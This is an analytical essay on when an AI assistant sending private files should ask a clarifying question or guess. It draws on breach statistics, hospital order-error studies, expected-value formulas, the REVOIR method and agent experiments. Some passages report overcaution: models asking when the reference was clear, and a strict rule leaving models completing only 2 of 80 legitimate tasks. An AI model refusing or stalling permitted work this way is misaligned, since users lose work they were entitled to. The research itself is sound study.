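People often send information to the wrong person even when no AI is involved. According to Chubb Bulleid's *ICO Statistics on Data Security Incidents*, a law firm's summary, organisations reported 2,970 data security incidents to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, in the first quarter of 2024. Data emailed to the wrong recipient made up 18% of them, more than any other type. Such emails were still the most common type of breach reported in Guernsey in early 2026, according to *Encouraging signs in latest personal data breach statistics* by the ODPA, the island's regulator. Breaches of all kinds reported to the ICO rose from 12,412 in 2024/25 to 17,431 in 2025/26, according to the ICO's *Performance overview*.

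These figures don't show how often people misdirect emails, because nobody counts the emails that reach the right person. The ICO (2024) also warns that its data covers only incidents that organisations discovered and reported. When asked how many times patients' data had gone to the wrong place, the ICO (2025) replied that it couldn't count the cases without extensive manual searches, because categories such as "unauthorised access" may contain more such cases.

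The harm from a misdirected message depends on what it contains. *Beyond Cyber* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May, contrasts a marketing email sent to the wrong person with one that reveals medical details. Its extreme example is a spreadsheet with sensitive details of more than 18,000 people in a British relocation programme for Afghans. The Ministry of Defence accidentally disclosed it in 2022, and the government then had to set up a secret relocation scheme for people on the list.

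The briefing also discusses a pension administrator that posted more than 400 benefit statements to old addresses. The Court of Appeal considered it unlikely that strangers had opened them, because the letters were visibly private and addressed to someone else. A wrong attachment sent to the right person is more likely to be opened. Priya is expecting a contract from the user, so she will probably open whatever arrives.

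For internal emails, the firm recommends linking to documents with restricted access instead of attaching copies. An assistant could do the same where the recipient's systems allow it. If it sent Priya a link to the lease, the user could prevent her from seeing the document by withdrawing access before she clicked.

Hospital data include counts of both correct and incorrect actions, which the breach figures lack. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches a hospital's order records for cases where a clinician places an order for one patient, quickly cancels it and then places it for another. Researchers telephoned clinicians shortly after such cases and confirmed that this pattern reliably indicates an order for the wrong patient.

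Clinicians at a large American health system placed about 21.4 million electronic orders in 2018, and 11,537 of them fitted the pattern. That is about one order in 1,850, or 32 a day. Half were for medication. Comparing this rate with the 26% in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's test would be misleading, because they wrote their tasks to be confusing, while the hospital figure covers all orders, including those where a mix-up was unlikely.

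The hospital count includes only mistakes that clinicians caught themselves. An assistant's users would probably catch a smaller share of its mistakes, because a clinician can see the patient's name while placing an order, but a user may not see which file the assistant sent.

Making the target easier to recognise may help. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) examined orders at a children's hospital system. When the patient's record included a photograph, the odds of a wrong-patient event were 40% lower, after adjusting for differences between patients, clinicians and ordering situations. Records with photographs may still have differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the photographs prevented errors. The nearest equivalent for an assistant might be to show the user the document's first page and signature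 before sending it.

### Time, interruption and annoyance

A user who is looking at the screen can answer "The services contract or the lease?" in a few seconds. But a user who has delegated the task may have put their phone away, and Priya, who may need the contract for a meeting in ten minutes, has to wait until the user sees the question. In that case, the delay is a much bigger problem than the effort of answering.

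Interruptions can also strain people without slowing them down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Mark, Gudith and Klocke interrupted people who were answering office emails. Participants finished faster than those who worked undisturbed, with no loss of quality, but they reported more stress, frustration and effort. The experiment didn't test questions about something the participants had just requested, which may be less disruptive. Still, an assistant that asks ten minutes later, when the user is busy with something else, probably causes more strain than one that asks at once.

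People will answer many questions if the questions seem useful. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, tested a system that helped people find a product by asking about it. Participants were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, though some stopped because they were tired or found the questions irrelevant. But they had agreed to a study built around answering questions, and a user who wants to send one email is likely to lose patience much sooner.

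In a later study of web search, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (2023), Zou and colleagues varied the quality of the questions. Good questions helped people find relevant information and made them more satisfied, but people did better with no question than with a poor or even middling one. The harm from asking therefore depends on whether the assistant can produce a useful question as well as on how often it asks.

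Some models ask even when the reference is clear. In the reservation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, when the search listed the one record that matched, Kimi K2.5 went ahead in only 44% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in only 23%. Users might start saying yes to such questions without reading them, and then miss one that matters. They might also stop delegating. Attaching a file to an email takes about a minute, so an assistant that needs two replies first saves the user very little time.

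### Questions the user cannot answer

If the assistant asks a question the user can't answer, the task may go unfinished. In the retail experiment, most of the original customer instructions contained only a name and a zip code, and none contained an email address. When the lookup returned both customers, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never changed the wrong account, but they often asked for an email address and then could not continue. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks each model completed.

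| Lookup and customer | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Both customers returned, original instructions | 2 | 9 |
| Both customers returned, customer knows their street | 17 | 19 |
| Both returned with partly masked streets, customer knows their street | 35 | 26 |
| Street check, customer knows their street | 35 | 29 |
| Only one such customer, who knows their street | 36 | 31 |

In all these settings, the two models avoided changing the wrong account. The number of tasks completed varied widely, depending mainly on whether the agent asked for something the customer could supply. The masked list and the street check both led the agent to ask about the street, which the customer knew.

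A strict instruction made the problem worse. The researchers added a note to the original lookup saying that other customers might match, and a rule that a result with this note did not establish who the customer was. With the original instructions, the note and the rule prevented every wrong change by the two newest models, but only because the models stopped making changes at all. Even when just one customer matched and that customer knew their street, the two models together completed 2 of 80 tasks, down from 67 of 80 without the note and the rule.

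Users may also answer incorrectly. In the product study by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 12% to 17% of answers contradicted the description of the product the person was looking for. In the retail experiment, with the original instructions and both customers returned, the 13 earlier models made 86 changes to the wrong account. In 67 of them, the agent had first questioned which account was right, and in 64 of those 67, the simulated customer had then either given a detail belonging to the wrong account or confirmed the agent's wrong choice. The customers had no email address of their own, so they often picked one from the list the agent had read out.

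A real customer might be less willing to claim a stranger's email address, but a user who has forgotten the details of last spring's contracts could just as easily approve the wrong one.

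## Weighing a question against a guess

If the assistant chooses contract A, it has a 69% chance of being right. Whether that is good enough depends on what it will do with the file. A developer can assign rough values to a right guess, a wrong guess and a question, then compare guessing with asking by expected value, the average result weighted by probability.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the assistant's best candidate is the record the user means. A right action gains *G*, a wrong one loses *L*, and a question costs *c*. If the user's answer always settles the matter, the two options are worth:

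- **Guess:** *pG − (1 − p)L*
- **Ask:** *G − c*

Guessing is at least as good as asking when *pG − (1 − p)L ≥ G − c*. This simplifies to *(1 − p)(G + L) ≤ c*, or

*p ≥ 1 − c/(G + L)*

A wrong guess leaves the user worse off by *G + L* than a right one would, because the user misses the benefit and also suffers the harm. The assistant should guess only if *G + L*, multiplied by the chance of a mistake, is no more than the burden of a question.

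Suppose that sending Priya the right contract scores 1, sending her the wrong document scores −9, and asking a question first subtracts 0.1. The assistant should then send A without asking only if the probability that A is the right contract is at least 1 − 0.1/10 = 0.99. At 0.69, guessing scores an average of 0.69 − 0.31 × 9 = −2.10 and asking scores 0.90, so the assistant should ask.

The assistant could also send nothing, which is worth 0. Guessing is better than sending nothing only if *p* is above *L/(G + L)*, which is 0.90 here. With *p* at 0.69, the user would be better off if the assistant sent nothing than if it guessed.

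These values are invented, and a real developer would know them only roughly, but the decision to ask doesn't depend much on them. Even if the wrong document did no harm and just failed to help (*L* = 0), the assistant would need a probability of 0.90 to skip the question.

### When the user can correct a guess

If the assistant opens A on the user's screen and they wanted C, they can say so and get C a moment later. Call the cost of this correction *k*. The user ends up with the right record either way, so guessing is worth *G − (1 − p)k*, and the assistant should guess when

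*(1 − p)k ≤ c*

If the penalty for a correction is 0.2 and the user would have to make one 31% of the time, the expected penalty for guessing is 0.31 × 0.2 = 0.062. This is less than the 0.1 penalty for asking, so the assistant should open A. Asking becomes the better choice once the penalty for a correction exceeds about 0.32.

The formula assumes that the user always notices a mistake. This matters for a disclosed guess, in which the assistant might attach A, say which document it is, and wait a minute before sending. If the user catches a wrong attachment with probability *d*, the expected cost of guessing is

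*(1 − p)[dk + (1 − d)(G + L)]*

| Action with contract A | Guess is worth | Asking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Open it for the user | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Send it after a delay, with the user catching 90% of mistakes | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Send it at once | −2.10 | 0.90 |

Delaying the send makes guessing far less harmful, but asking is still better unless the user would catch about 99% of mistakes. A one-minute delay therefore protects a user who is watching the screen much better than one who has put their phone away.

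### When the answer may be wrong

Users also give wrong answers. If an answer is wrong at rate *e* and the assistant follows it anyway, asking is worth *(1 − e)G − eL − c*. Asking is then better than guessing only if

*(1 − p − e)(G + L) > c*

The question has to reduce the chance of a mistake, from *1 − p* to *e*, by enough to justify asking it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) proves a condition of the same form for an assistant that must decide whether a new statement reflects a real change in the user's preferences or comes from an attacker. There, a question is worthwhile if the penalty for asking plus the error rate of the answer is below the error rate without asking. Dividing the formula above by *G + L* gives the same result.

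For Priya's contract, asking is better than guessing if fewer than 30% of answers are wrong. But the assistant could also send nothing, and asking is better than that only if fewer than 9% are wrong. In the product-search study by Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 12% to 17% of answers were wrong. People probably know more about their own contracts than about a product they have just seen described, but if their answers were that unreliable, the assistant shouldn't send a file based on one reply alone. It could combine the answer with the other clues, or show the user the document before sending it.

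"I don't remember" is less dangerous than a wrong answer because it doesn't mislead the assistant. If users could answer only half the time, and the assistant sent nothing when they couldn't, asking about Priya's contract would still be worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

### The value of information

Ronald Howard set out the general theory in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves if the assistant learns the answer before it acts, leaving aside the burden of asking. For sending the contract, the best option without an answer is to send nothing, which is worth 0. With a reliable answer the outcome is worth 1, so the information is worth 1 and easily justifies a question whose burden is 0.1. For opening the file, the outcome is worth 0.938 without an answer and 1 with it, so the information is worth only 0.062.

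Information has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action. Leaving aside the burden of asking, accurate information that the assistant uses well can't have negative value, because the assistant could always do what it would have done without it.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft applied this kind of reasoning to a software assistant in 1999. His program, LookOut, read a user's email and could help schedule meetings. It compared the expected values of doing nothing, asking whether the user wanted help, and going ahead without asking. In 2018, Sudha Rao and Hal Daumé III used the expected value of perfect information to rank clarifying questions, so a system could ask the one whose answer would help most.

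### How REVOIR decides

The formulas above need a short list of outcomes with known values. Real requests are more open-ended, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model estimate the values by simulation. Their method, published in September 2026, is called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. At each turn, it works as follows:

1. **List what the user might want.** This is the weighted set of hypotheses described earlier. In the question-answering experiments there were five.
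2. **Value acting now.** The model drafts a reply or action, scores it against each hypothesis, and averages the scores using the weights.
3. **Propose questions.** The model writes several candidate questions, five in these experiments.
4. **Simulate the answers.** For each question, the model imagines how a user with each hypothesis in mind would reply. It then revises the weights, drafts a new action and scores that action.
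5. **Subtract the costs.** The system deducts the cost to the user of reading the question and writing the answer.
6. **Compare.** The assistant asks the best question only if the result is higher than the value of acting now. Otherwise it acts.

If the user can correct a mistake, the system also simulates the correction and adds the value of trying again to the value of acting now. This serves the same purpose as the formula with *k*.

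The penalty for a message depends on how much the user is willing to read and write. In one configuration, there is no penalty for an assistant message of up to 100 words or a user message of up to 50 words. Above these limits, the penalty rises steadily and reaches 1 at twice the limit. It accounts for long questions, but not for the user's circumstances, such as being in a meeting.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, which can make it undervalue a question that needs a follow-up. For example, the assistant might ask "Is this for work or for the flat?" when the probabilities are 0.69 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.21 for C. If the user says "the flat", the assistant can safely send the lease (B), but if they say "work", it still can't choose safely between A and C, so it sends nothing. The assistant can therefore send a file only 10% of the time, so a method that looks one step ahead would value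 the question at 0.1, which equals the penalty for asking it. With a second question about A and C, the pair would be worth about 0.81 after penalties. A single question that lists all three documents would be worth 0.90.

### Why less uncertainty may not help

A common alternative is to choose the question that reduces uncertainty the most. Researchers measure uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

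*H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of possibility *i*, and the result is in bits. A question's expected information gain is the average fall in entropy once the user answers.

This can favour a useless question. Suppose the user has two identical copies of A, one in a Work folder and one in Downloads, and the draft C is also in Work. The user means the Work copy of A with probability 0.4, the Downloads copy with probability 0.4, and C with probability 0.2.

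| Question | Information gain (bits) | Expected outcome before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it in Work or Downloads?" | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| "The signed version or the draft?" | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The folder question removes more uncertainty, but much of it is about which copy of the same document to use. If the user says "Work", the assistant still doesn't know whether to send A or C. The signature question leaves the assistant unsure which copy the user had in mind, but that makes no difference to Priya.

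Information gain also doesn't account for the stakes. The assistant is just as uncertain about which contract the user means when opening it as when sending it, but it needs an answer only before sending. Hossain and colleagues' system has this limitation. It asks when the entropy of its choice among six ways to treat a new statement exceeds a threshold, which they set so that it would ask at most once every twelve interactions. This limit prevents constant questions but doesn't reserve them for the decisions that matter most.

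Information gain is a special case of the value of information. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that the two measures are the same when the only goal is to assign a high probability to the user's true intention and there are no penalties. They used this to build a version of REVOIR that seeks information for its own sake and compared it with the original.

### What the tests found

The first test, CondAmbigQA, contains 2,000 ambiguous questions about public facts, each with a set of possible meanings. GPT-4o-mini played a user who had one of those meanings in mind, and also graded the final answers from 0 to 1. In one version the conversation ended with the assistant's first answer, while in the other the user could correct that answer. The researchers tested several models and reported the most detailed results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

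| Method | Questions, no corrections allowed | Score | Questions, corrections allowed | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest limits | 2.0 | 0.526 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest limits | 9.1 | 0.536 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 0.556 |
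| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 0.541 |
| Model reasons and decides for itself | 3.8 | 0.541 | 4.5 | 0.6 | 0.568 |
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |

The same model scored 0.619 when the researchers gave it the correct answer to rephrase, so there was little room for any method to stand out. For this small model, REVOIR's main benefit was asking fewer questions. With the smallest word limits, it scored about the same as the model deciding for itself, but asked half as many questions when the user couldn't make corrections. REVOIR used about four times as many tokens, which may be worthwhile if the user's time is more valuable than computing time. With two stronger models, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini, REVOIR also gave more accurate answers than the models did when they decided for themselves.

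When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked about half as many questions. With the largest limits, the total number of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9. With the smallest limits, the total rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. For every other method in the table that asked questions, the total increased, most of all for the method that kept asking until its entropy was low. That method could not account for the possibility that a correction might be less trouble than another question.

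Greater reasoning effort made models less likely to ask. When GPT-5.4-mini decided for itself whether to ask, it asked very few questions at any effort setting above "low", and its answers improved little and unevenly. The researchers found similar trends in other reasoning models, and suggest that the models used the extra effort to compose a better answer without considering whether they needed more information.

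This seems to conflict with the reservation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where gpt-oss-120b became much more careful with greater effort. In that experiment, the model could open a second record, and the tool's description warned that the action was permanent. A question about a public fact comes with no second record and no warning. Greater effort may help when the model has something to check and a clear reason to check it, but these experiments don't isolate that cause.

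One model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, did well without asking, and often answered several meanings of a question at once. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it named the actors from five productions. With more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions, partly because the grading didn't penalise length. An assistant could sometimes do the same with private records. If the user asks how much notice their contract requires, it can reply that the signed version requires 60 days and the draft 30. This doesn't work for sending a file, because sending all three documents would give Priya the lease.

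The second test, ADAPT, simulates a kitchen with more than 230 objects. The assistant must prepare a meal for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of preferences that the finished meal satisfies. All methods used Llama-3.1-70B.

- Without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 51.5% of preferences for users in the training group and 49.5% for new users. This was about as good as an assistant that always asked, with about one-eleventh as many questions.
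- With such examples, it satisfied 58.8% and 56.0%. A model that the original benchmark's researchers had trained for the task reached about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions.

The result without examples is more relevant to deciding when to ask, because the assistant can also learn from the examples what people tend to like. Both results suggest that an assistant can skip many questions without doing worse.

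No real users talked to the assistants in either test. In a small check, people agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases. The researchers also had the simulated user say things like "I don't remember exactly" in a fifth of its replies. REVOIR still did well, while the methods that relied on the model's own judgement got worse as such replies became more common. Neither test involved private records or actions that could harm someone else, so the results show that REVOIR can reduce the number of questions an assistant asks, but not that it can safely decide whether to send a file.

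### A fixed duty to look or ask

Zhao and colleagues' look-or-ask standard instead requires the assistant to look or ask before an irreversible action, even if there is a 99% chance that only one contract fits.

The best argument for such a rule is that the assistant doesn't know *p* well enough. Suppose it reports 99% confidence but is right only 95% of the time. Sending without asking then has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, while the loss from a needless question is never more than 0.1. To be reasonably sure that an assistant is right at least 99% of the time, a developer would need about 300 confirmed cases in a row without a mistake, and the evidence would apply only to requests of the same kind. Most users will never provide that many.

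The assistant may also misjudge *L*. It may not know that the draft contains comments about Priya, or that the lease names another tenant who never agreed to any risk. Guessing can also exceed the assistant's authority, because the user asked it to send a particular contract, not to choose one that was probably right. A fixed duty to look or ask is also easier to audit, because a reviewer can see from the log whether the assistant did either, without judging whether its probabilities were reasonable.

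A proof by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, cited in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), offers some further support. It shows that an agent must keep asking for help at a steady rate or risk catastrophe. However, the proof concerns disasters that nobody can repair, and it calls for a steady rate of questions rather than a question before every irreversible act.

The best argument for weighing is that not all irreversible actions are serious. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send a friend the photo from lunch, and sending the wrong one carries a penalty of only 0.5. The threshold is 1 − 0.1/1.5 = 0.93, so an assistant that is 95% sure should send the photo. Under a fixed duty, it would have to ask if it couldn't check whether another photo fitted. Over many requests like this, the questions could burden the user more than the mistakes would.

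Weighing can also account for risks that the duty misses. Suppose the user wants a contract from February but says "last spring", and a complete search of the spring months finds exactly one contract. The assistant has checked that a spring contract exists and that only one fits, so the duty allows it to send that contract, even though it is the wrong one. An assistant that allowed a 20% chance that the right record was missing from the results would put *p* at 0.80 at most, so with a threshold of 0.99 it would ask.

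The two approaches agree about Priya's contract. Both require the assistant to search first, since a search takes little effort and may show which version the user means, and then to ask if A and C both remain plausible. Both also allow a guess if the assistant discloses it and the user can undo it. Under either approach, users can avoid the question by giving clear permission, such as "send her whichever is the latest". The approaches differ mainly when an irreversible mistake would do little harm, or when the assistant is nearly certain.

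A developer can combine them by applying the fixed duty to a short list of actions, such as sending private files to other people, making payments and permanently deleting records. For everything else, the assistant would weigh asking against guessing. This seems the better choice while assistants' confidence in their choice of private records remains largely untested. It limits the damage when a probability is wrong, without requiring the assistant to ask before it opens a file. Even when the assistant has met the duty for an action on the list, it should still use its probabilities to decide when to ask, as in the February case.

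### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company intends its models to behave. According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version included "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as a guideline. Guidelines rank last of the five levels of authority that OpenAI listed in September 2025, so other instructions, such as a user's request to stop asking questions, can override them.

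OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent should act only within a scope the user has agreed to, explicitly or implicitly. It should prefer reversible actions, and minimise and disclose irreversible ones. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask "as appropriate". This resembles the value of information, since a question matters most when a different answer would change the action.

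The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions in situations their instructions don't explicitly cover. A new subsection on context describes how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This guidance applies directly to a request for "my usual restaurant". OpenAI also revised its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, according to a release note reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

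In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises many of the new version's examples because several considerations all favour the same answer, so the examples teach little about hard cases. Choosing between signed contract A and draft C is a hard case because memory favours A, but the harm from a wrong guess favours asking.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, also relies mainly on judgement. Anthropic wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on longer autonomous tasks, and suggests that Claude keep working while it waits or make its choices clear and reversible. It wants Claude to be especially careful before potentially destructive actions, because that is when pausing to confirm is most likely to be worth the delay.

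Both companies therefore favour weighing a question against a guess over always asking, with extra care before actions that are hard to undo. Neither company says how sure the assistant should be before it sends a file. Anthropic's advice about destructive actions also applies more clearly to deleting a contract than to sending one, although an email sent to the wrong person can be just as permanent.

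AI models don't always follow their developers' published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When each company's own model judged the replies, Anthropic's model followed its company's rules in about 82% of cases, OpenAI's in 76% and Google's in 64%. These models are now old, and the Anthropic rules came from an earlier constitution. Some apparent failures resulted from the wording of a rule. For example, judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR because OpenAI's text called for a disclaimer and generic advice. A developer who wants an assistant to ask before sending private files should test whether it does, even if the model's published rules seem to require it.

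### When to ask during a long task

If a user asks the assistant to summarise last spring's contract, compare it with a new offer and send the result to Priya, starting with the wrong contract can spoil every later step. Gulati and colleagues measured how the value of an answer to a clarifying question changes as an agent works through a task.

The researchers took tasks from three sets of tests and removed one important detail from the instructions. The agent started work without it. After 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the task normally took, the researchers supplied the detail in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON." The study covered 84 versions of the tasks and more than 6,000 runs.

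The clearest results came from MCP-Atlas, a test of short tasks that use online tools. The agent wasn't told what to produce when the goal was missing, or which data to use when an input was missing. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| When the agent received the detail | Missing goal (%) | Missing input (%) |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 80 | 57 |
| After 10% of the task | 78 | 46 |
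| After 30% | 50 | 36 |
| After 50% | 44 | 36 |
| After 70% | 39 | 32 |
| After 90% | 39 | 25 |
| Never | 40 | 33 |

Learning the goal after 10% of the task was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30% most of the benefit was gone. Information about the input lost its value more slowly after an early drop. The researchers suggest that agents can partly work out missing inputs by exploring.

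The explanation is that an agent can't easily recover work it has already based on a wrong assumption. If *C(t)* is the share of actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing detail, the researchers' model sets a limit on the value of an answer at that time:

*value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))*

If 60% of the work so far depended on the choice of contract, the answer is now worth at most 40% of what it was worth at the start.

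The results don't support a general rule that an answer after the midpoint is worse than no answer, although the researchers also conclude this. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, agents that learned the goal after 90% of the task succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% for those that never learned it. Late answers about inputs helped there too. On a third set of tasks, success rates were too low to show much of a pattern. Some groups were also small, with only 18 combinations of task and model for missing goals in MCP-Atlas.

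Agents that were free to ask usually did so late, if they asked at all. In 300 further sessions on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude completed 11% of its tasks and GPT-5.2 only 3%, so asking more often didn't ensure success. Newer models have replaced all three, and their timing may differ.

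For private records, the best time to ask is usually just after the search, before the assistant begins any work that depends on the choice. The user is also more likely to be at the screen then, so a question is less disruptive.

In the longer task, the assistant would find A, B and C, see that the new offer is for services, and set the lease aside. It would then ask whether to use the signed contract or the draft before summarising either. If the user doesn't reply, it can still analyse the new offer, since that will be useful whichever contract they choose. It shouldn't send the result to Priya until the user answers.

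## Wording the question, or presenting the guess

An assistant that decides to ask about Priya's contract could say "Which contract?" or "The signed services contract or the draft?" The second question takes slightly longer to read but is much easier to answer. People make the same choice whenever they only partly understand each other, and their choices are a useful guide for an assistant.

### How people settle what they mean

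In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated eight pairs of Stanford students with a screen between the two partners. Both partners had the same 12 cards, each showing an abstract figure made of simple shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and described them so that the other, the matcher, could arrange theirs the same way. The pairs could talk freely, and they did the task six times, with the cards in a new order each time.

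Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director started with "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" and ended with "the ice skater".

The matchers often helped work out which figure the director meant. In the first round, they asked for more description for 36% of the figures. For 37%, they suggested a detail themselves and asked the director to confirm it, as in "kind of standing up?" By the sixth round, these rates had fallen to 3% and 2%. Across all rounds, the pairs misplaced only 2% of the figures.

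Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that people try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker who is short of time, or unsure what the listener will recognise, offers a rough description and lets the listener say what is missing. "The contract from last spring" is a normal way to start such an exchange. The listener saves both of them effort by saying exactly what is unclear, because a bare "What?" leaves the speaker to work out what went wrong.

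*Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) reports similar behaviour around the world. The researchers recorded families and friends talking in 12 languages, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners signalled a problem 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. About 92% of these signals were of three types.

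| Type | Example from the study | Average length (characters) | Equivalent for Priya's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | 3.7 | "What do you mean?" |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | 10.4 | "Which contract?" |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 | "The signed services contract?" |

In all 12 languages, listeners tended to ask the most specific type of question they could. "Huh?" was most common when a listener had probably missed the words. The estimated probability of an open request was 39% in ordinary conditions, but 76% to 78% if there was noise, if two people were talking at once, or if the listener was busy. The more specific the listener's question, the shorter the speaker's reply was relative to the original remark, and "yes" is often enough after a restricted offer.

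Asking a specific question takes the listener extra work, but it takes little for an assistant that has already opened the files, so the assistant has even less reason than a person to ask "Which contract?" With a restricted offer, though, a user who is unsure may agree with whatever the assistant suggests. In the retail experiment described earlier, simulated customers sometimes confirmed the wrong account. Naming two or more candidates is just as specific and doesn't push the user towards one of them.

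### Choosing a question by what it separates

To compare questions, the assistant can group the candidates by the answer each would produce. After the user answers, it would choose the most likely record in the matching group. Its overall chance of choosing correctly is therefore

*P(right) = sum over the possible answers of the highest P(r) in that answer's group*

For Priya's contract, the probabilities are 0.69 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.21 for C. The table assumes that the user answers correctly, that the lease is also a final version, and that the user means one of the three documents.

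| Question | Groups | Chance of choosing correctly | Chance that only one record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A, B and C | 0.69 | 0 |
| "The work contract or the lease?" | A and C; B | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| "The final version or a draft?" | A and B; C | 0.90 | 0.21 |
| "The signed services contract?" | A; B and C | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| "The signed services contract, the draft or the lease?" | A; B; C | 1.00 | 1.00 |

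Asking about the version is better than asking about work, because C is a more likely alternative to A than B is. But the assistant usually still can't send anything after the user answers. If the user says "the final version", the probability of A rises to 0.69/0.79, or about 0.87, well below the 0.99 required by the earlier calculation. The last column is therefore the better guide when a mistake would be serious. Asking "The signed services contract?" is as likely to lead to the right choice as asking about the version, but far more likely to leave only one record. Naming all three documents establishes which one the user means in one turn.

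An assistant can comfortably list three or four candidates in a message, each with a short description, but probably fewer if it reads them aloud, since the user has to remember the first while listening to the last. If a dozen contracts match the user's reference, the assistant should first ask about one attribute, such as what the work was, and then list the contracts that remain.

One or two such questions may be enough. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, studied shopping conversations in which a customer's description may fit several items on display. They calculated how many questions an ideal assistant would need if it always asked about the attribute that best divided the remaining items. Of the 782 ambiguous references in the test set, 550 needed one question, 184 needed two and 33 needed three. Only 12 could not be resolved with the available attributes.

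The simulated customer in that test always knew the answer, but real users don't always, so the attribute that divides the list best is not always the best one to ask about. Suppose 12 contracts fit, four from each month from March to May. Asking which month would reduce the list to four, while asking about the work might leave five. The question about the work is still safer, because people are much better at remembering what a document is about than when they used it, and if the user names the wrong month, the assistant will discard the right contract.

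### Writing the message

For Priya's contract, the assistant could write:

> I haven't sent anything yet, because three contracts from last spring fit your description. Should Priya get the signed services contract, its unsigned draft, or the lease for the flat? If you mean a different one, what was it for?

The message is short, but each part has a purpose.

It starts by saying that nothing has gone out, so a user who glances at it won't assume the job is done. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same in the reservation experiment by Zhao and colleagues, and added that it had stopped because a cancellation can't be undone.

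The descriptions state what distinguishes the documents. A and C may have the same title and parties and nearly the same text, so repeating those details would only make the message longer. The important difference is the signature. If the message listed only file names such as "Contract_v3" and "Contract_v3b", the user would have to open both files and compare them.

The message also uses details the user is likely to remember. The studies of office documents and email described earlier suggest describing a document by its type, subject and purpose. In the card experiment, 90% of later references relied only on lasting properties, such as a figure's shape, and 2% relied solely on passing circumstances, such as its place in the previous round. "The second file I showed you yesterday" is therefore a poor description, even if the assistant has an exact log of what it showed. A date can help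 to confirm a choice, but it shouldn't be the only difference mentioned if the documents differ in other ways.

If the user has their own name for a document, such as "the studio deal", the assistant should use it. The pairs in the card experiment needed fewer words over time because they kept to descriptions that both had accepted. An assistant that remembers a name the user has confirmed may not need to ask next time.

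The last sentence serves as a "none of these" option and also prompts the user for the detail a new search would need. If the list had only "none of these", the assistant would have to ask for that detail after the user chose it.

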